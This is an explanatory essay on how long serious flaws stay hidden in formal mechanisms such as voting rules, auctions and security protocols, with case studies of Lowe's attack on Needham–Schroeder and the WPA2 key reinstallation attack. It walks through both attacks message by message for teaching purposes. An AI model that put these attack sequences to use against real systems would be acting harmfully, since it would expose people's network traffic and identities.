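# How Long Serious Flaws Stay Hidden in Formal Mechanisms

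## What counts as a hidden flaw and how its age is measured

A formal mechanism is a set of rules stated exactly enough that anyone can derive its outcomes from its inputs. Voting rules, auction rules and the formulas that allot seats in a parliament are formal mechanisms. So are authentication protocols, which computers use to confirm whom they are communicating with. AI researchers have added goal specifications, which are formal statements of what an AI system should pursue or how it should learn what to pursue. Exact rules are easier to analyze, and mathematicians have proved theorems about many of them. Yet some had serious flaws that nobody reported for years or decades, sometimes despite a published proof of security. Knowing how long such flaws usually stay hidden helps people decide how far to trust a mechanism that nobody has yet broken.

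### Three small mechanisms

*Cryptographic Protocols* (Schäfer, 2023) defines a cryptographic protocol as a series of steps and message exchanges between several parties that serves a security objective. Every step must be defined clearly enough that nobody can misunderstand it. *Cryptographic Protocols II*, a UT Austin lecture on computer security, gives a two-message example. Alice picks a secret key K, signs it with her private key, encrypts the result so that only Bob can open it, and sends it to him. Bob decrypts it, signs K with his own private key, encrypts the result for Alice, and sends it back. The aim is for the two to share a secret key and for each to be sure who the other is.

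A voting method is a function from the voters' ballots to a group decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates the subject with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most first places wins, so A wins with eight. But 13 of the 21 voters rank A last, so A would lose a two-way contest against any other candidate by 13 to 8.

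In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) gives a short proof. If your value v is above the highest rival bid p, every winning bid earns you the same v − p, so no bid does better than v. If v is below p, winning would cost you more than the item is worth, and bidding v avoids this by losing the auction.

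### Threat models, proofs and verification

A threat model lists what an attacker can and cannot do. *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, describes two traditions of writing one. In the symbolic model, messages are algebraic terms, and the attacker can compute only with the listed operations and equations. For example, the equation Dec(Enc(m, k), k) = m means that decrypting with the right key recovers the message. If this is the only equation, an attacker with the whole key can read the message, but one with half the key learns nothing about it. Each valid equation the modeller leaves out makes the modelled attacker weaker than a real one. In the computational model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is a randomised program with limited running time, so having half the key does help.

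A security proof is a mathematical argument that no attacker within a threat model can break a stated property. Cryptographers often write the property as a game that the attacker tries to win. They change the game step by step until they can calculate the attacker's chance of winning, and they bound how much each step could have raised that chance, usually by assuming that some problem is hard. The result may be that any attacker running for at most time t succeeds with probability at most ε. If the proof assumes that a problem is hard, the result holds only if that assumption is true. Requiring a proof does not guarantee much by itself. Bernstein (2023) observes in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* that if any reduction from one system to another is accepted, a proof that X is as secure as X qualifies.

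Formal verification means checking by computer that a model of a mechanism has a stated property. Mödersheim (2018), in *Protocol Security Verification Tutorial*, sets out to describe the protocol, its goals and the intruder so precisely that "the protocol is secure" is a mathematical statement, either true or false. A model checker is a program that searches the possible runs of the model for one that violates the property. A machine-checked proof is an argument whose every step a program has verified. Some protocols are secure for up to N sessions and insecure beyond that, so the result can depend on how far the search extends. Tools without such a limit exist, but they may never finish because the general problem is undecidable. Barbosa and colleagues add that computer-aided proofs are "only as good as the statements being proven", and that experts can struggle to reconstruct those statements.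 Dax (2025), in *Advancing Security Protocol Verification*, calls the formal verification of cryptographic protocols a significant challenge.

### Four things that go by the name of flaw

A mechanism has a serious flaw when following it as written defeats an aim it was meant to serve. People use the word "flaw" more loosely, so four things need to be separated.

A proof can contain an error even when its theorem is true. Suppose someone "proves" the auction theorem by checking only the case where v is above p. The argument fails, but a few more lines repair it. Barbosa and colleagues note that errors in pen-and-paper security proofs can go unnoticed for years. Such an error counts as a serious flaw only if it concealed a real failure of the mechanism, and the error and the failure may be discovered at different times.

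A break is a failure of the mechanism itself under the conditions for which its designers offered it. The two-message protocol has a break if those conditions include dishonest participants. After Bob opens Alice's message, he has the key K with her signature on it. The signed content doesn't name Bob as the intended recipient, so he can encrypt the signed key for a third person, Carol, and send it to her in Alice's name. Carol verifies the signature and concludes that she shares a secret with Alice, but Bob can read everything Carol then encrypts with K.

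A failure outside the stated assumptions does not disprove the theorem. The auction proof treats p as a number that your own bid does not affect. If the seller opens the sealed bids early, he can invent a rival bid just below yours, which makes bidding your full value a costly mistake. Barbosa and colleagues describe this as a familiar trap in cryptography, where authors reduce a design to its core to keep the analysis manageable, and attackers exploit what was left out. Whether a failure is a break or falls outside the assumptions depends on what the designers wrote down. Bob's trick on Carol is a break if the threat model includes dishonest participants, but falls outside the assumptions if the model covers only outsiders. UT Austin presents the protocol and then asks what its assumptions are, and nobody can classify the attack until that question is answered. Failures outside the assumptions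 belong in any count of serious flaws if the adopters relied on the mechanism for the aim that failed.

A trade-off is unavoidable when no rule can deliver everything people want. In the election above, C beats every rival in two-way contests, by 13 to 8, 11 to 10 and 14 to 7. The eighteenth-century theorist Condorcet held that such a candidate should win. His contemporary Borda wanted to add up each candidate's votes across all the two-way contests, which gives B 44 points and C only 38. Any rule that elects one person here must disappoint either Condorcet or Borda. Calling that a flaw in the rule would be odd, because every replacement would also fall short in some way. But a rule can still defeat an aim its adopters cared about without their knowing it. The surprise is then a serious flaw for them, even if someone later proves that some surprise was inevitable.

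Counting hidden flaws also requires deciding how strong the evidence for a break must be. Bernstein examined 69 cryptographic designs submitted to a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. He counted a design as broken only if published attacks made its smallest proposed version easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher, and he counted every doubtful case as unbroken. His figures therefore cover only known failures, and he warns repeatedly that the true failure rate could be much higher. Such a strict test also makes flaws look older at discovery, since a suspicion may circulate for years before somebody demonstrates an attack.

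### Choosing the two dates

Latency is the time between a mechanism's publication or adoption and the first public report of the flaw. Software researchers have long faced the same choice of dates. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, lists six events in the life of a vulnerability, which do not always occur in this order: introduction, discovery, private exploitation, disclosure, public exploitation and the release of a fix. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measure from the code change that introduced the weakness to the change that fixed it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used a private collection of secret software flaws and measured only from when a researcher privately found the flaw, so an average from either of these two studies is a poor guide to the quantity measured in the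 other.

An invented example shows how much a flaw's measured age depends on which start and end dates are chosen. In 1970 a mathematician proposes a formula for allotting council seats, and a city adopts it in 1982. In 1991 an official notices that a party can lose a seat by gaining votes, but tells nobody. A journal article reports the problem in 2000.

| Clock starts at | Ends at private notice (1991) | Ends at publication (2000) |
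|---|---|---|
| Proposal (1970) | 21 years | 30 years |
| Adoption (1982) | 9 years | 18 years |

The same flaw lasted 9 years or 30, depending on the dates used. Counting from the first election held under the formula could shorten these figures, and counting until the formula's defenders conceded the point could lengthen them. None of these choices is wrong. Time since proposal measures how long experts had to find the flaw, while time since adoption measures how long a city was exposed to it. The date someone first noticed the flaw privately is the best guide to how hard it was to see, but that date is rarely recorded, and a finder who means to profit from the flaw has good reason not to record it. General acceptance has no clear date. The first public report is practical to use because it is a dated document.

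Amendments make it harder to decide when a flaw began. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a weakness in the Linux operating system that programmers introduced in 2015, removed about a year later without realising that it was a security problem, and put back six months after that. They count the whole span as one lifetime. By contrast, Bernstein treats the revision of a signature scheme, which its designers had changed to avoid a known attack, as a new design. For a voting rule or a protocol with several versions, it makes sense to start from the first version that had the flaw.

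### The hazard rate

A single latency is an anecdote. For a collection of flaws the useful quantity is the hazard rate, written h(t): the chance per unit of time that someone finds a flaw of age t, given that it is still hidden. Let S(t) be the share of flaws still hidden at age t. In a short interval dt, people find a fraction h(t)·dt of those that remain, so S shrinks at the rate h(t)·S(t). Adding up those losses from age zero gives

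S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The share of flaws still hidden at a given age depends only on the total hazard up to that age. If the hazard h is constant at 5% a year, 61% of flaws remain hidden after 10 years, 37% after 20 and 8% after 50. The average latency is then 1/h, or 20 years, and the median is about 0.69/h, or just under 14 years. A constant hazard described the software data reasonably well in studies by Alexopoulos and colleagues and by Ablon and Bogart.

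Discoveries can become less frequent even if the hazard is constant. In a model that Rescorla uses, a product starts with N flaws and people find them at the rate N·b·exp(−bt), where b is the hazard for each flaw. The rate falls because fewer flaws remain, though each remaining flaw is as easy to find as before.

The hazard can also fall even if nobody loses interest, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws have a hazard of 50% a year and half have 2%. The average is 26% at first. After five years people have found nearly all the easy ones, and the average hazard among the rest is about 6%. Five years without a discovery are therefore less reassuring than they seem, since we would expect roughly the same if only hard flaws were left.

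Calendar time may be the wrong measure of a flaw's age, because a mechanism that nobody examines for 20 years has not been tested. Bernstein discusses a model in which the chance of a break rises with the time people spend searching, and every cryptographic system is eventually broken. But the model gives each system its own rate, so it fits any broken system and also any unbroken one, which may just need more time. It is not obvious how to get a testable prediction from such a model.

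S(t) describes flaws, but an observer sees mechanisms, some of which have no flaw. If a fraction q of mechanisms have one flaw each and the rest have none, the share publicly broken by age t is q·(1 − S(t)). A low count of broken mechanisms can mean that q is small or that S(t) is still large, and you can't tell which from the count alone.

### Censoring and famous cases

Some flaws are still hidden when a study ends, so their latency is known only to exceed the time elapsed. This is called censoring. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are alive when a trial closes, and Ablon and Bogart used the medical solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each discovery, it compares the number of flaws found with the number still hidden and under observation, so a flaw still hidden after ten years counts as ten years of survival. The method assumes that the censored flaws would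 later have been found at much the same rate as the rest. Ablon and Bogart left out flaws in software that its makers no longer maintained, because survival methods are usually meant for populations in which every member eventually dies.

They could do this because they had a list of flaws that the public did not know about. Nobody has such a list for voting rules or protocols. Rescorla had the same problem with public software data and called it "unmeasurable censoring", because a researcher does not know that a flaw exists if nobody finds it before the study ends. The found flaws then seem to have stayed hidden for less time than flaws in general, since none can have a latency longer than the age of its mechanism. The effect is strongest for new designs. Bernstein points out that if a committee skips every design already broken, none of the designs it chooses has a known break on the day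 it chooses them.

Fame has the opposite effect, because people retell the cases where a flaw stayed hidden for decades, not the ones where someone caught it within a month. A calculation shows how badly the two effects can mislead. Suppose a large group of flawed mechanisms were all published 30 years ago, and a flaw becomes famous only if it stayed hidden for more than 15 years.

| Constant hazard | True average latency | Average among flaws found so far | Average among famous flaws |
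|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 2 years | 2 years | 17 years |
| 2% a year | 50 years | 13.5 years | 22 years |

When flaws are found quickly, the famous cases overstate the typical wait more than eightfold. When flaws are found slowly, the famous cases understate it by more than half, because 55% of the flaws are still hidden. The two lists of famous cases look much alike, even though the true averages differ by a factor of 25. The lists would differ in how many cases they contain. At the slow discovery rate, about 19 in every 100 flaws would be famous by now, compared with about 1 in 1,800 at the fast rate. To use that difference, a researcher needs a count of all the mechanisms of the same kind and age, including those in which nobody has found a flaw.

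## Needham–Schroeder: an authentication protocol broken after 17 years

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed two protocols by which two computers could confirm each other's identity over a network that an enemy controls. One uses symmetric encryption, where the same key locks and unlocks a message, and the other uses public-key encryption, where anyone can lock a message but only its recipient can unlock it. The public-key protocol had a flaw that nobody reported until 1995, and a widely read 1989 proof had concluded that the protocol worked. Needham and Schroeder ended their paper by warning that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors" that normal use is unlikely to reveal.

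### The three core messages

The public-key protocol has seven messages. Four of them only fetch public keys from a server, so Alice and Bob can skip these if they already have each other's keys. The other three handle authentication. Each party generates a nonce, a random number used in only one run of the protocol. Below, Na is Alice's nonce, Nb is Bob's, and {X}Kb means X encrypted with Bob's public key.

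| Message | Content | What the receiver should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice to Bob | {Na, Alice}Kb | Someone claiming to be Alice wants to talk |
| 2. Bob to Alice | {Na, Nb}Ka | Bob is there, because only Bob could have read Na |
| 3. Alice to Bob | {Nb}Kb | Alice is there, because only Alice could have read Nb |

Message 1 does not prove that Alice sent it, since anyone can write her name and encrypt it with Bob's public key. Each party proves its identity by returning the other's nonce. At the end, Alice and Bob also share two nonces that they believe nobody else knows. Needham and Schroeder suggested numbering later messages starting from one of these nonces, so that an outsider would not know which number to put on a forgery.

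### Lowe's attack and repair

Lowe's *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (1995) considers a dishonest network user, here called Charlie. He has a public key like everyone else, so Alice may open a session with him in good faith. He can intercept messages and send new ones, but he cannot guess nonces or read messages encrypted for other people. His attack runs two sessions at once.

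| Step | Sender and receiver | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Charlie | {Na, Alice}Kc |
| 2 | Charlie, posing as Alice, to Bob | {Na, Alice}Kb |
| 3 | Bob to Alice, intercepted by Charlie | {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 4 | Charlie to Alice | {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 5 | Alice to Charlie | {Nb}Kc |
| 6 | Charlie, posing as Alice, to Bob | {Nb}Kb |

In step 1, Alice sends Charlie an ordinary opening message. Charlie decrypts it, encrypts the same contents for Bob and sends them in Alice's name. Bob replies with Na and a new nonce, Nb, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read this reply, but Alice is expecting a message of the same form from him, so he forwards it unchanged. Alice finds her own nonce in it, assumes that Nb came from Charlie, and sends Nb back to him. Charlie passes it to Bob, who now believes that Alice has set up a session with him, though she never tried to.

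Alice and Bob both follow the protocol exactly. If Bob then accepts the two nonces as proof of identity in later messages, Charlie can go on writing to him as Alice. In Lowe's example, Bob is a bank, and Charlie sends the nonces with an order to transfer £1000 from Alice's account to his own. Meadows pointed out in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that Charlie still can't read what Bob sends to Alice, and can't supply Alice's digital signature if Bob asks for one. Even then, Bob wrongly believes that Alice started a session with him.

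The repair is to add Bob's name to message 2, making it {Bob, Na, Nb}Ka. At step 4 Alice would then open a message naming Bob when she expected one naming Charlie, and she would stop. Charlie can't change the name because he can't open the message, and he can't write a replacement because he doesn't know Nb. UT Austin's two-message protocol has a similar gap, since its signed key does not name the intended recipient. *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1994), published a year before Lowe's paper, includes a design principle that covers this gap, which is that a message should name anyone whose identity affects its meaning. Lowe cited this principle in support of the repair.

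### The 1989 proof

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) introduced a formal logic for checking what each participant in a protocol is entitled to believe. It is usually called BAN logic, after the authors' initials. An analyst can write that Bob believes a key is good, that Alice once said X, that X is fresh (nobody sent it before the current run), or that Y is a secret known only to Alice and Bob and perhaps to people they trust. The analyst translates each message into such statements, lists what the participants believe at the start, and applies the logic's rules to find out what they may believe at the end.

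Two rules matter most for the public-key protocol. If Bob believes that Y is a secret he shares with Alice, and he receives X combined with Y, he may believe that Alice once said X. If he also believes that X is fresh, he may believe that Alice still believes X. Bob starts out believing that Nb is fresh and is a secret he shares with Alice. When he receives message 3, which contains Nb, he concludes that Alice sent it recently. Burrows and colleagues translated the message as including the statement that Na is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, so Bob also concludes that Alice believes this.

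In Lowe's attack that conclusion is false, because Alice thinks she shares Na with Charlie. The derivation starts from Bob's belief that Nb is a secret between him and Alice, which stops being true when Alice sends Nb to Charlie at step 5. Meadows explained in 1996 that the logic relies on participants not divulging secrets, and the attack needs one who does. Burrows and colleagues had already written that they made no attempt to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal" or with the unauthorized release of secrets.

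The translation of message 2 hid the problem as well. The real message contains two nonces and no names. In the logic it became a statement that Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, with Na attached as proof of who sent it. The formal version therefore named Bob, whose name Lowe's repair later added to the real message. Under the guideline given by Burrows and colleagues, an analyst may translate a message as X only if the recipient could deduce that the sender believed X. Alice could deduce this about Bob only if she already knew that the message belonged to a session with Bob. Burrows and colleagues acknowledged that an analyst must know the whole protocol to translate any one message. Here, the analyst used knowledge of how the protocol was meant to run to add information that the message lacked.

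Lowe later called the 1989 argument "an incorrect proof". That is fair if the proof was supposed to show that nobody could impersonate Alice, but less fair to the derivation, which follows the rules from stated assumptions. The logic was also useful for the questions it could express. Burrows and colleagues used it to find two exploitable weaknesses in a draft of the X.509 communication standard. Paulson, in *The Descent of BAN*, praised the logic's treatment of freshness and its short proofs, in which each step translates easily into plain English. But he noted that it ignored all unencrypted information, so an analyst could "verify" a protocol that broadcast its secret key.

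### The search with FDR

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe analyzed the protocol's three core messages with FDR, a model checker. An FDR user describes a system and a specification in CSP, a notation for communicating processes. FDR then checks whether the specification allows every sequence of events the system can produce.

Lowe's system had one initiator, Alice, one responder, Bob, and one intruder. Alice and Bob each had one nonce, so each could take part in only one run. The intruder had its own identity, public key and nonce. It could intercept any message, decrypt anything encrypted with its own public key, write new messages using nonces it knew, and replay encrypted material it could not read. The intruder could take any of these actions at any point, and FDR searched the combinations without Lowe programming a particular attack.

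Lowe tested two requirements. The first was that Alice should complete a session with Bob only if Bob had taken part in it, and FDR confirmed that the protocol met this requirement. The second was that Bob should complete a session with Alice only if Alice had started one with him. For this requirement, FDR returned a sequence of eight events, including the six messages in the table above, that ended with Bob ready to accept Alice, who had asked only for a session with the intruder. He reported that such tests typically took less than two minutes.

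After the repair, FDR found no attack on this small system. That left open whether an intruder could succeed with more users, more runs, or people acting as both initiator and responder. Lowe answered with a proof by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. The key step concerns a nonce that an honest user sends out in a form the intruder can't read. If the intruder later returns that nonce, he must have replayed the encrypted text in another run, as the message with the same number, and learned the nonce from a later message of that run. There are then two cases:

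- **The intruder poses as Bob to Alice.** Only Bob can read Na in message 1, so the intruder must replay that message to Bob. This takes one run by Alice and one by Bob. The small system already includes both, and FDR found no attack there.
- **The intruder poses as Alice to Bob.** Only Alice can read Nb in message 2, so the intruder must replay that message to Alice. The repaired message names Bob, so Alice accepts it only if she is running the protocol with Bob. But then Bob is right to believe that she is, and nobody has deceived him.

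Finally, Lowe showed that several intruders working together are no stronger than one. If they all use the same name, key and nonce, honest users respond as before, so the attack still works.

The proof assumes that nobody can read or alter an encrypted message without the key. Lowe pointed out that this assumption fails for cipher block chaining, a method of encrypting long messages, because under certain conditions an attacker can cut one encrypted message into smaller valid ones. The proof also assumes that nobody can mistake the encrypted part of one message for that of another. Meadows used the NRL Protocol Analyzer, a tool built for cryptographic protocols, to show how the original protocol can fail without this kind of assumption. In one attack it found, the intruder opens a session with Bob in Alice's name, using a nonce of his own, and intercepts Bob's reply. He sends the reply to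 Alice as if it were the first message of a new session. If Alice's software can mistake a nonce for a name, it reads Bob's nonce, Nb, as the caller's name and asks the server, without encryption, for the public key of "Nb". The intruder overhears Nb in the request and can then complete the session with Bob. Meadows noted that designers can usually prevent this by formatting messages properly.

Lowe probably first found his attack with FDR rather than by hand, but his own papers don't settle the question. His 1995 paper explains the attack in ordinary prose, mentions no tool, and only conjectures that the repaired protocol is safe. His 1996 paper describes using FDR "to discover an attack", then notes that the 1995 paper had already reported the same one. Meadows, who analyzed the protocol at about the same time, wrote that Lowe used FDR to find the attack, and she cited both of his papers.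 Paulson, in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, also credited model checking, though he dated the discovery to 1996. None of these sources describes a discovery by hand.

How much credit FDR deserves depends on whether Lowe built his model before he knew of the attack. FDR could find the attack only because the model let Alice open a session with the intruder. If Lowe built the model first, a general description of a hostile user was enough. Otherwise, he already knew which possibility the model had to include.

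### What the 1978 paper assumed

According to Paulson, who knew Needham personally, Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the attack, and so were other senior security researchers. They objected that Lowe had changed the threat model. The 1978 paper assumes an intruder who controls every communication path and can copy, alter, replay and forge messages. It does not give that intruder an account on the network, and it offers its protocols to "principals that choose to communicate securely". In *Keynote Address*, Needham (2000) described the original assumptions as honest people, correct programs and a "thoroughly wicked" environment. Those assumptions exclude Charlie, and Paulson concluded that the protocol was correct by its own design criteria.

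The text of the 1978 paper supports this only in part. It never states that every user of the network is honest. The remark about people who choose to communicate securely is about a different limitation, that Needham and Schroeder had not tried to force anyone to do so. Other passages suggest that some users might be hostile. Alice has to be sure that the server sends her Bob's public key and not that of "some miscreant", which suggests that miscreants may have public keys. In the symmetric protocol, the server's reply to Alice must name Bob. Otherwise an intruder could replace Bob's name with X in Alice's request, and she would unknowingly talk to X. This would be a much bigger problem if X were the intruder's accomplice than if X were honest. The paper also describes digital signatures that a sender can't credibly disown, so Needham and Schroeder did think about participants who cheat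 each other. Needham's defenders could reply that this was a separate problem with its own protocol.

For Bob to be safe, the assumption of honesty also has to cover everyone with whom Alice opens a session, including people Bob has never heard of. In Lowe's attack, Alice and Bob are both honest and want to communicate securely, but Bob is deceived because Alice contacted someone else who was dishonest. Assuming that everyone is honest may have been reasonable for a research network in the 1970s, but it is a strong assumption for the "large networks" in the original paper's title.

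Needham was in a good position to know what he and Schroeder had meant, and a reader in 1978 could have understood the paper as he did. On that reading, Lowe's attack falls outside the stated assumptions and is not a break, but it still exposes a serious flaw if people relied on the protocol in networks with some dishonest users, as Lowe's bank would have done. Burrows and colleagues may have encouraged wider reliance in 1989 by writing that Bob could attribute a later message to Alice if it contained her nonce and was encrypted with his public key, an inference that Lowe's attack makes unsafe.

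### What the 17 years measure

The flaw's latency is 17 years, counting from when Needham and Schroeder published the protocol to when Lowe published the attack. That figure is a poor estimate of how long people had been looking for this kind of flaw. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* traces the standard attacker in formal analysis to a 1983 paper by Dolev and Yao. In Paulson's account, that attacker may also be a registered user. Counting from 1983 gives 12 years, and counting from the 1989 proof gives six. If Needham was right about the original aim, the count should start when people first relied on the protocol in networks with untrustworthy users, but nobody recorded that date. Paulson wrote in *The Descent of BAN* that researchers had only recently recognized the danger from corrupt insiders.

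The attack is also short. It uses six messages across two sessions, and a reader can check it by hand in a few minutes. The hard part was thinking to ask what would happen if Alice talked to a dishonest participant. The long delay is therefore weak evidence that the flaw was technically difficult to find, and better evidence that a shared assumption can keep experts from considering the case that exposes a flaw.

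The flaw went unnoticed even though researchers were studying the protocol. In *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, Denning and Sacco (1981) studied how an attacker could reuse compromised keys. Lowe credits them with pointing out that the public-key protocol does not show whether the keys from the server are current, so an intruder could replay an old one. That flaw was in the messages that deliver the keys, and Lowe reported the one in the three core messages 14 years later. In 1989, Burrows and colleagues went through all seven messages and again discussed the problem with old keys.

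### The symmetric-key protocol and its replay problem

The other protocol in the 1978 paper had a flaw that became public much sooner. Alice and Bob each share a long-term secret key with a server, Kas for Alice and Kbs for Bob. The server creates a new session key, Kab, for their conversation.

| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Alice to server | Alice, Bob, Na |
| 2. Server to Alice | {Na, Bob, Kab, {Kab, Alice}Kbs}Kas |
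| 3. Alice to Bob | {Kab, Alice}Kbs |
| 4. Bob to Alice | {Nb}Kab |
| 5. Alice to Bob | {Nb − 1}Kab |

Alice knows that Kab is new because it arrives with her own nonce. Bob has no such evidence, and Needham and Schroeder wrote that his position was "not so good", since he could not recognize a replay of message 3 unless he remembered every key Alice had ever used. They added messages 4 and 5 to protect him, but these show only that someone who knows Kab is present now, not that Kab is new.

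Denning and Sacco considered an attacker, Charlie, who recorded message 3 of a past conversation and later obtained its session key. He can send the recording to Bob, decrypt Bob's challenge with the old key, and return the right answer. Bob then accepts him as Alice, and Charlie can repeat this for as long as Bob's long-term key stays the same. Denning and Sacco proposed adding timestamps, which also make the last two messages unnecessary. *Authentication Revisited* acknowledged the criticism in 1987 and offered another solution. Burrows and colleagues describe this repair as starting the exchange with Bob, so that he too can have evidence that the session key is fresh.

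This weakness appears in BAN logic as a gap in the proof. Bob's part cannot be completed after message 3 unless the analyst assumes that the key is fresh. Burrows, Abadi and Needham called that assumption dubious and wrote that Needham and Schroeder had not realized they were making it. Analysts could state freshness in the logic, but they had no comparable way to check whether Alice might be talking to a dishonest user. Denning and Sacco had reported the replay problem without the logic eight years before this formal analysis.

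Anderson and Bond, in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, defended the symmetric protocol much as Needham defended the public-key one. They wrote that the missing guarantee of freshness was not necessarily an attack, because the inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. Both flaws therefore came to light when someone relaxed an assumption. Denning and Sacco allowed for a stolen key, and Lowe for a dishonest user. The first flaw took three years to find and the second took 17, though both protocols appeared in the same paper. This may be because Needham and Schroeder had pointed out Bob's weak position in the symmetric protocol, so critics knew where to look. They gave no such hint about the name missing from message 2 of the public-key protocol.

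## Protocols with security proofs that were broken later

The 1989 proof for the Needham–Schroeder protocol was not meant to cover dishonest users. By the 2000s, cryptographers wrote proofs against much stronger attackers, and standards bodies adopted designs that had such proofs. Two of these designs later failed badly. In 2017 researchers broke WPA2, which protects most Wi-Fi connections, even though the theorems about its parts were true. In 2018 researchers broke OCB2, an encryption method in an international standard, and showed that its security theorem was false.

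### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is part of IEEE 802.11, the technical standard for Wi-Fi. A device such as a phone shares a secret with a router. On a home network, the secret comes from the password. They use this secret to agree on a new session key, then encrypt their traffic with that key. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the agreement, known as the four-way handshake. In the table, A and B are random numbers and r is a message counter.

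| Message | Content | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Router to device | A, r | Chooses B and computes the session key |
| 2. Device to router | B, r, authentication code | Computes the same session key |
| 3. Router to device | Encrypted group key, r + 1, authentication code | Installs the session key and the group key |
| 4. Device to router | r + 1, authentication code | Installs the session key |

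Both sides compute the session key by applying a public mixing function to the shared secret and the values A and B. An eavesdropper can see A and B but lacks the secret. Only someone with the session key can compute the authentication codes, so an attacker can't alter messages 2 to 4 unnoticed. The message counter lets each side reject replayed messages. The router uses the group key for broadcasts to all its devices.

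In WPA2, a device computes the session key before sending message 2 but starts encrypting with it only after message 3, when it installs the key. Installing the key also sets a packet counter to zero, and the device raises this counter by one for each packet it encrypts.

Radio messages often get lost. If message 4 does not arrive, the router sends message 3 again in case the device missed it. But if the device did receive the first copy and only its reply was lost, the second copy makes it reinstall the same key, which resets its packet counter to zero.

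### How a repeated counter value exposes traffic

WPA2's ciphers turn the session key and the packet counter into a keystream, a string of bits that looks random. The device combines the packet with the keystream by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same keystream again restores the packet. Two packets with the same counter value have the same keystream:

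| | First packet | Second packet |
|---|---|---|
| Original bits | 0110 | 0011 |
| Keystream | 1011 | 1011 |
| Encrypted bits | 1101 | 1000 |

An eavesdropper who can guess the first packet can compute the keystream, 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011. The keystream then reveals the second packet, 1011 ⊕ 1000 = 0011, without the eavesdropper learning the session key.

Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, presented a way to force this repetition, which he had developed with Frank Piessens. The attacker copies the router's network on another radio channel and lures the device onto it, so that all messages pass through the attacker. The attack then has four steps:

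1. The attacker relays messages 1, 2 and 3 unchanged. The device installs the session key and sends message 4.
2. The attacker blocks message 4. The device considers the handshake finished and may start sending encrypted data.
3. The router has received no reply, so it sends message 3 again, and the attacker delivers it.
4. The device installs the same key again and resets its packet counter. Its next packets repeat counter values it has already used.

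The attacker does not need the password or have to forge any handshake messages. The second copy of message 3 comes from the real router, with a valid authentication code and a new message counter, so it passes the checks against forgery and replay. In the sequence that Vanhoef presented, the device encrypts its second message 4. The attacker can predict the contents of that message and so recover the keystream for a counter value that the device uses again after the reset.

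The damage depended on the cipher and the software. With CCMP, the usual choice, an attacker could decrypt and replay packets from the device but had no practical way to forge them. With TKIP, an older cipher, the attacker could also forge packets from the device, and with GCMP, a newer one, could forge them in both directions. Windows and iOS did not reinstall the session key, so an attacker could only replay broadcasts to them. Some versions of Linux and Android were much more vulnerable, because their Wi-Fi program responded to the repeated message by installing an all-zero key.

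### What the WPA2 proofs covered

At least three papers had proved the handshake secure by then. He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, gave a separate proof for each section of the protocol. *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i* concluded that the handshake also had universal composition security, a property meant to hold even when other protocols use its output.

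The third proof appeared in 2017, the year of the attack. Brzuska and Jacobsen, in *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11*, considered an attacker who tries to tell the session key from a random string. They changed this game in three steps:

- They ended the game if any random number in the handshake occurred twice. With N sessions and numbers λ bits long, this raises the bound on the attacker's advantage by at most N²/2^(λ+1), which is tiny for long numbers.
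- They guessed which device and router the attacker would target. This multiplies the rest of the bound by the number of possible pairs.
- They replaced the mixing function with a truly random one. An attacker who could notice the difference would have broken the mixing function itself.

After these changes the session key is a random string, so the attacker can do no better than guess. The argument still holds under the reinstallation attack, because that attack reveals nothing about the session key.

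This model has no packet counter. Brzuska and Jacobsen assumed that each party sets its session key only once, and they left out the encryption of data. They also remarked that message 4 "serves no cryptographic purpose" and could be omitted, which is correct for the secrecy of the key. Omitting it might even have prevented the attack, since the router would not have been waiting for a reply to message 3. Vanhoef suggested a similar defense, in which routers would stop resending message 3, but he did not know how much this would harm reliability.

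Other cryptographers had proved the encryption secure. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, pointed out in Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* that those proofs require the counter values never to repeat. Together, the two sets of proofs established the following:

- The attacker does not learn the session key.
- If the attacker does not know the session key and no counter value repeats under it, the traffic is secure.

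Proving WPA2 traffic secure also required showing that the handshake never makes a counter value repeat. Nobody showed this, and the handshake could in fact make values repeat. A universal composition proof does not fill this gap if its model delivers each key only once, because the attack works by delivering the same key again. The attack refuted none of these theorems, but it did break the protocol, because WPA2 exposed traffic when devices followed it as written.

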